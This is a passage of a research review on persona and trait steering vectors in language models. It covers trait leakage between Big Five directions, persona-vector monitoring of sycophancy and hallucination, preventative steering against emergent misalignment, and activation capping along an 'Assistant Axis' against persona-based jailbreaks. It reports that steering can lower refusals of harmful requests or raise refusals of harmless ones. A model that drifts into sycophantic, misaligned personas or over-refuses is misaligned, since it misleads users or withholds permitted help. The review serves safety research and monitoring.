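Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, question whether a trait has one fixed direction. They argue that a model's activations for different personas lie on a curved surface, where directions change from place to place, just as north points a different way through space from London than from Sydney. A vector that changes only extraversion in the default assistant could therefore also change other traits when the model is playing another character.

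One study recorded activations for about 2,000 prompted personas on three models and estimated that the activations lie on a surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. That is well above the five of the Big Five traits, but the personas also differed in profession, background and values, so the extra dimensions may not be personality traits.

Xu and colleagues tested the geometry by using distances between activations to predict which of two personas would behave more like a third. On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from straight-line distance were correct 62.1% of the time, and predictions from distance along the surface 68.2%. More than a third of this gain came from weighting common and rare directions differently, which is also possible in a flat space.

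They then steered the model gradually from one persona to another. For the pairs with the most curved paths along the surface, Big Five scores moved in the right direction in 69% of steps on the curved path, compared with 52% on a straight line. For pairs with nearly straight paths, the two methods did about equally well. Curvature seems to matter for some changes of character, but the experiment does not measure leakage, because moving between whole personas changes several traits by design.

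Combinations of traits also suggest that single-trait vectors are incomplete. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied eight psychological functions, such as extraverted intuition and introverted thinking. For each of twelve combinations, they built a vector from fictional characters with high or low combined scores, then tried to reconstruct it from the single-function vectors. The vectors for the functions in each combination worked better than unrelated ones but left a substantial part unexplained. Since each vector came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters, some of the unexplained part could reflect the particular characters chosen.

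### Whether the contrast source explains the disagreement

Feng and colleagues report nearly orthogonal vectors, and steering one trait changed other traits much less than it did for Bhandari and colleagues. Feng's "nervous" vector changed carelessness only 18% as much as nervousness. The closest comparison in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* is the orthonormal neuroticism vector on Llama, which raised neuroticism by 3.25 points and lowered conscientiousness by 2.50, or 77% as much.

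The source of the contrasting examples could contribute to this difference. Feng and colleagues had the model write its own examples under opposite instructions, whereas the two studies that found strong overlap both used Big5-Chat. If the open-minded speakers in those dialogues also tend to be chattier, the openness vector will contain some extraversion. But Big5-Chat's speakers also followed trait instructions, so both contrasts come from persona instructions. Overlap also cannot explain the 77% figure, because Bhandari and colleagues had already removed it from the vectors they used.

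Differences in testing probably matter at least as much, especially if the judge inferred conscientiousness from answers to questions about neuroticism. The self-description vectors of Blas and colleagues don't help settle the question because λ doesn't measure how much steering one trait changes the others. None of these studies changes the contrast source while keeping the layer, strength and test the same.

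The model's default character can also hide leakage. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steering one model raised its score for hyperbole by an average of 42 points but slightly lowered its score for respectfulness, which was already high. Leakage that made such a model more respectful would be much harder to detect than leakage that made it less respectful. Researchers therefore need to steer in both directions and report each result relative to the unsteered model.

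### Human correlations, approval, agreement and role-play

Some leakage may reflect real connections between human traits, which a model could learn from its training text. Other leakage may come from something that the trait vectors share by accident. These explanations predict different side effects when researchers steer a model towards openness:

| Possible cause | Expected side effect |
|---|---|
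| Human correlations (Big Two) | Extraversion rises, and the other three traits change much less |
| Social approval | Extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness rise, and neuroticism falls |
| Agreement with questionnaire items | Each score depends on how the inventory keys its items |
| Role-play | Other traits shift the same way whether steering is towards or away from openness |

Approval is a plausible cause because people generally see four of the Big Five traits as good and neuroticism as bad. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026), the coordinates for valence, or how pleasant a concept is, are positive for conscientiousness (0.42), openness (0.32), agreeableness (0.16) and extraversion (0.14), and negative for neuroticism (−0.21).

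The leakage that Bhandari and colleagues found largely fits this pattern. On Llama, the orthonormal openness vector raised the other three positive traits by 1.9 to 3.0 points and lowered neuroticism. The leaks on Llama also showed traces of the human structure, averaging 2.6 points between traits in the same Big Two group and 1.9 between groups. On Ministral, the averages were 1.9 and 2.0 (leaving out the neuroticism vector, which did not work), so the grouping made no difference. Approval does not explain why the conscientiousness vector lowered extraversion on Llama by 1.1 points.

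Approval and the Big Two predict the same signs for the four pairs that Blas and colleagues checked, so those pairs cannot separate the two explanations. Pairs from different groups, such as agreeableness and extraversion, would be more useful, but they would not separate the explanations completely. As Yap notes, psychologists sometimes extract a single general factor from people's Big Five scores, so leakage along an approval axis could also mirror human data.

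Agreement bias is easier to recognise on an inventory. Someone who agrees with every item of the IPIP-50 scores high on both openness and neuroticism, whereas seeking approval moves those scores in opposite directions. Role-play is easy to miss in the tables of Bhandari and colleagues because they report the score for steering towards a trait minus the score for steering away from it. If acting a part raises extraversion by one point in both cases, the subtraction removes that increase.

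Researchers could test the role of approval by including both appealing and unappealing examples on each side of the contrast. The high examples for extraversion would include loud and domineering people as well as friendly ones, and the low examples would include attentive listeners as well as cold loners. If the new vector no longer raises agreeableness, approval probably caused the leak. This test would be harder for the dark triad, because appealing examples of callousness are difficult to write. Approval cannot be the only link between the dark-triad traits, because turning down Berg and Lulla's dark-triad features lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy while narcissism rose.

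## Using trait vectors to control a model's character

Trait vectors can measure a model's character as well as change it. Developers can use them to watch for unwanted shifts, choose training data, and stop a trait from developing during fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of the work by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes all three uses on Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It mainly covers evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). None of these is a Big Five trait, though evil overlaps with the dark triad, so using these methods on traits such as extraversion would require separate evidence.

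### Monitoring a model and its training data

Monitoring relies on a projection, which measures how far an activation h lies along the trait vector v:

p = h · v / |v|

Here |v| is the vector's length. For the three-number vector used earlier, v = (0.8, 0, −0.8), the average high example has a projection of 0.85 and the average low example −0.28. If the projection of a model's replies rises from −0.2 to 0.6 during a conversation, the model is drifting towards the trait.

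Anthropic tested this kind of monitoring with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Projections onto the trait vector were higher for prompts that led to evil, sycophantic or invented answers. The difference appeared before the model began its reply, so a monitor could raise a warning before the user sees any of it. But gradual drift is harder to detect than the difference between openly contrasting instructions. Confounds in the vector also affect the monitor. If a sycophancy vector contains a general tendency to say yes, a conversation full of correct Yes answers will score high for sycophancy.

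Researchers can also use projections to compare training methods. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) fed the replies of several trained models to the original model and projected the original model's activations onto seven persona vectors. Two training methods kept every trait within about ±0.3, while training by imitation caused large shifts. Because the activations all come from the original model, this method measures the text of the replies and would miss any internal change in a trained model that didn't affect that text.

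Anthropic screened training data by estimating how much each sample in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, would strengthen a trait. Models trained on the highest-ranked samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and the lowest-ranked samples usually had the opposite effect. This held even after an LLM judge had removed samples that openly showed the trait. Some flagged samples looked harmless. For example, answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. A developer would still need to know how much useful data the method discards.

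*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's Big Five trait scores from projections onto persona vectors. These estimates could help detect drift, but only if they change when the model's behaviour does.

### Steering towards a trait to prevent it

Fine-tuning can change a model's character by accident. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. A developer can subtract the trait vector whenever the fine-tuned model generates text, but Anthropic found that this made the model less capable. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. While the vector is present, it supplies the shift towards the unwanted trait, so the weights don't have to learn that shift from the training data.

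In a simplified picture, the data push the model a distance d along the trait direction and the vector supplies α of it:

shift learned by the weights = d − α

With d = 3 and α = 2, the model keeps a shift of 1 after the vector is removed. With α = 4, the shift is −1, so the model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

Two results are consistent with this account. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, applied the method to data that would not have increased sycophancy or hallucination, so d was about 0. Both traits fell from their normal level to roughly zero. Drake and Eberstadt did the opposite in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), steering a model away from a misaligned persona during training. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 51%, although they ran each condition only once.

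Overshooting is welcome for sycophancy, because less of it is nearly always better. It would be a problem for extraversion, because a developer who only wanted to prevent an increase in the trait could end up with an introverted model.

Chen and Arditi also tested how much preventative steering interferes with learning. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which made it more likely to make things up. It answered about 6% of questions on these facts correctly before training and 93% after ordinary fine-tuning. They compared preventative steering, applied during training, with steering applied afterward, setting each just strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level. Accuracy was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training. Preventative steering left the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, intact.

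Preventative steering worked less well for Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026). In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, they fine-tuned three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%. At the highest strength they tried, steering still left sycophancy at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. They added the vector at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer, which may explain much of the difference.

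The closest alternative is inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. This works only if the model follows the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes three setups in which the model did not, for example because it refused to write hate speech. In those setups, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked well in two of the three. Across all nine setups in the paper, the results are too uncertain to firmly rank the best methods.

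In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani and colleagues found that preventative steering matched or beat inoculation prompting in several small experiments. Two of these are weak evidence because they used just eight questions, and ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time, which left little to prevent. Their sycophancy experiment is more interesting because the result depended on which prompts were used to build the vector. A vector built from prompts close to the training task beat the inoculation prompt, while one built from less closely related prompts did worse.

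### The Assistant Axis

Sometimes a developer wants to hold on to a model's default character rather than adjust a trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates this default from other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle, and had each model answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role.
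2. An LLM judge removed answers that did not play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role.
3. The models answered the same questions as themselves.
4. The researchers subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average for the default assistant.

Role-play is a confound in trait vectors built from persona instructions, but it is what the Assistant Axis measures, because that axis contrasts the model as itself with the model playing someone else.

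The axis also captures some personality traits. Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete self-descriptions. The models more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful, which suggests agreeableness. Gemma's descriptions also became less extraverted and less neurotic, and Llama's became less open. A vector that raises extraversion or openness might therefore also move a model away from its default character.

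Much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors taken from early pretraining checkpoints still steered the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Post-training apparently does more to adjust how strongly a model expresses a character than to create one.

To study drift, Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Replies far from the default end tended to be followed by more harmful ones (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance is not harmful in itself, since angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more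 harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues limit drift with activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. With τ = 2, an activation whose projection is 3 is unchanged. If the projection is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5v, which raises the projection to 2. Replacing min with max sets an upper limit instead, which a developer could use to cap neuroticism, for example.

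Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to elicit them through a persona, without lowering capability scores. Lu and colleagues applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Without capping, the prompts elicited harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% cut they would still work about a quarter to a third of the time. Lu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on others.

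### Which traits a vector can move

Before building a vector, it helps to know whether the model already shows the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* sorts 53 traits, including the Big Five, by how strongly the unsteered model shows them, as scored by an LLM judge from 0 to 100, and by how much steering raises that score.

| Label | Unsteered score | Average gain | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
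|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable contrast | 1 | 5 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out the evil trait, for which the standard method produced no vector. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated styles such as hyperbole.

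These labels reflect the audit's test more than the model itself. A trait that starts at 92 can gain at most 8 points, so it counts as natural however good its vector is. The audit also steered only towards each trait, so a developer might still be able to turn down a trait labelled natural. The gain is an average over layers. If steering raised a trait by 40 points at one layer and by nothing at four others, the average would be 8 and the trait would count as intractable, even though a developer could use the layer that works. The thresholds also leave a gap. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b started at 76.0 and gained 10.3, which fits none of the three definitions, but the audit treats it as steerable.

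An instructed contrast can't produce a trait vector if the model always refuses to perform the trait. The method needs an average over high-trait responses, and gpt-oss-20b wrote none when the system prompt asked it to be evil. Keeping the refusals in the high-trait set would not help, because the vector would then capture refusal. Partial refusal is easier to handle. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), which shows users how a model's traits change during a conversation, lost many toxic and sycophantic examples to Llama's refusals. It solved this by sampling five responses per prompt and using a better judge. A failed extraction doesn't prove that the model lacks a direction for the trait, since the audit obtained a working "evil" vector by other means.

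Developers also can't always combine two traits. The audit tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both fell by more than 20 points. All 40 of these failures involved two steerable traits. However, the audit applied both vectors at full strength, which pushes the activations further than either does alone, so weaker settings might have worked for some pairs.

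### Training a trait into the weights

A developer can also change a model's character by training it. In July 2026, researchers published ten adapters (small sets of added weights) for Llama-3.1-8B, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. For each one, they described a character high or low in the trait and had a larger model write good and bad examples of that character's replies. They trained the adapter to prefer the good examples, then trained it further on the model's own reflections and conversations in character.

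An adapter has a strength setting much like a steering coefficient:

W′ = W + sΔW

W is the original weights, ΔW is the adapter and s is its scale. A negative s reverses the trait, and adding several adapters combines them. Each of the ten adapters shifted its own trait more than the other traits, both on multiple-choice questions and in writing scored by an LLM judge. Capability scores tended to fall when the scales of the combined adapters totaled more than about 2.

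Some adapters changed the models' behaviour as well as their self-descriptions. Gemma-3-27B, which expresses frustration when it cannot solve a problem, did so less with an adapter that lowers neuroticism. But a control adapter, trained to leave all five traits unchanged, changed how often Llama wrongly apologised almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. If we compared the high-agreeableness model only with the original, we would therefore attribute to agreeableness an effect that came largely from the training procedure.

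Prompts, vectors and adapters have different practical strengths:

| | System prompt | Trait vector | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Minutes to write, plus extra text in every conversation | About 3 to 13 GPU-hours per trait for a full search | Generated training data and a training run |
| Reversibility | Edit or delete the text | Change or remove it, even in the middle of a reply | Rescale or remove it without retraining |
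| Robustness | May fade over a conversation | Depends on layer and strength, and a prompt can override it | Stable over 15 turns in one small test |

The GPU-hours come from the 53-trait audit, which tried 30 combinations of layer and strength. In the 15-turn test, a system prompt lowered openness at first, but openness then drifted back to its usual level. It stayed low with an adapter or activation capping. The test used only 20 conversations per setting. The researchers also did not match the strengths of the three methods, so the effect of a more forceful prompt might have lasted longer.

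Training does not necessarily produce a stronger trait. In Feng and colleagues' tests on PersonalityBench, fine-tuning scored 9.61 out of 10, almost the same as their vectors, though scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference. For a temporary change or an experiment, a prompt or a vector takes fewer resources than training. An adapter makes more sense for a character that has to last through long conversations. Where neither a prompt nor a vector is strong enough alone, the two can be combined.

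### Checks before claiming a change of character

A developer should run these checks on the exact configuration that users will get, including the vector, layers, strength and system prompt. They should compare each result with those from the unsteered model and from a good personality prompt.

1. Use inventory items that played no part in building or tuning the vector. Include positively keyed and reverse-keyed items, and repeat the test with the answer options in reverse order.
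2. Collect writing on prompts that don't invite the trait, such as a question about lost keys. Remove sentences in which the model describes itself, then have judges score the rest for the trait and for coherence.
3. Give the model decisions with stated stakes and score only what it chooses or does. Confirm that the choices respond to the stakes and that at least one intervention can change them.
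4. Measure the other traits with separate questions for each, steering both towards and away from the target. A projection onto the Assistant Axis can reveal whether the model has also left its default character.
5. Test refusals on both harmful and harmless requests, using more than one benchmark.

The refusal check is easy to skip when a trait sounds harmless, but steering can change refusals even when other measures look fine. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, preventative steering barely affected MMLU scores or coherence. Yet steering against hallucination cut Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark from 91% to 6%, while hallucination fell only to 70%. Much of the drop in compliance may have come from repairing damage done by the fine-tuning data, which had weakened refusals.

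The sycophancy results differed between benchmarks. On the same model, compliance stayed at 48% on one, fell from 67% to 61% on another and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. A developer who ran only one could have reported no change, an improvement or a deterioration.

Changing a model's Big Five traits can also affect its safety. Adapters that lowered agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests, and adapters that raised it made the model refuse more harmless ones. Feng and colleagues observed that safety training protected against directly harmful traits but not against some risky personality traits. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that a persona's safety under prompting did not predict its safety under steering, so tests of a prompted persona can't replace tests of a steered one.
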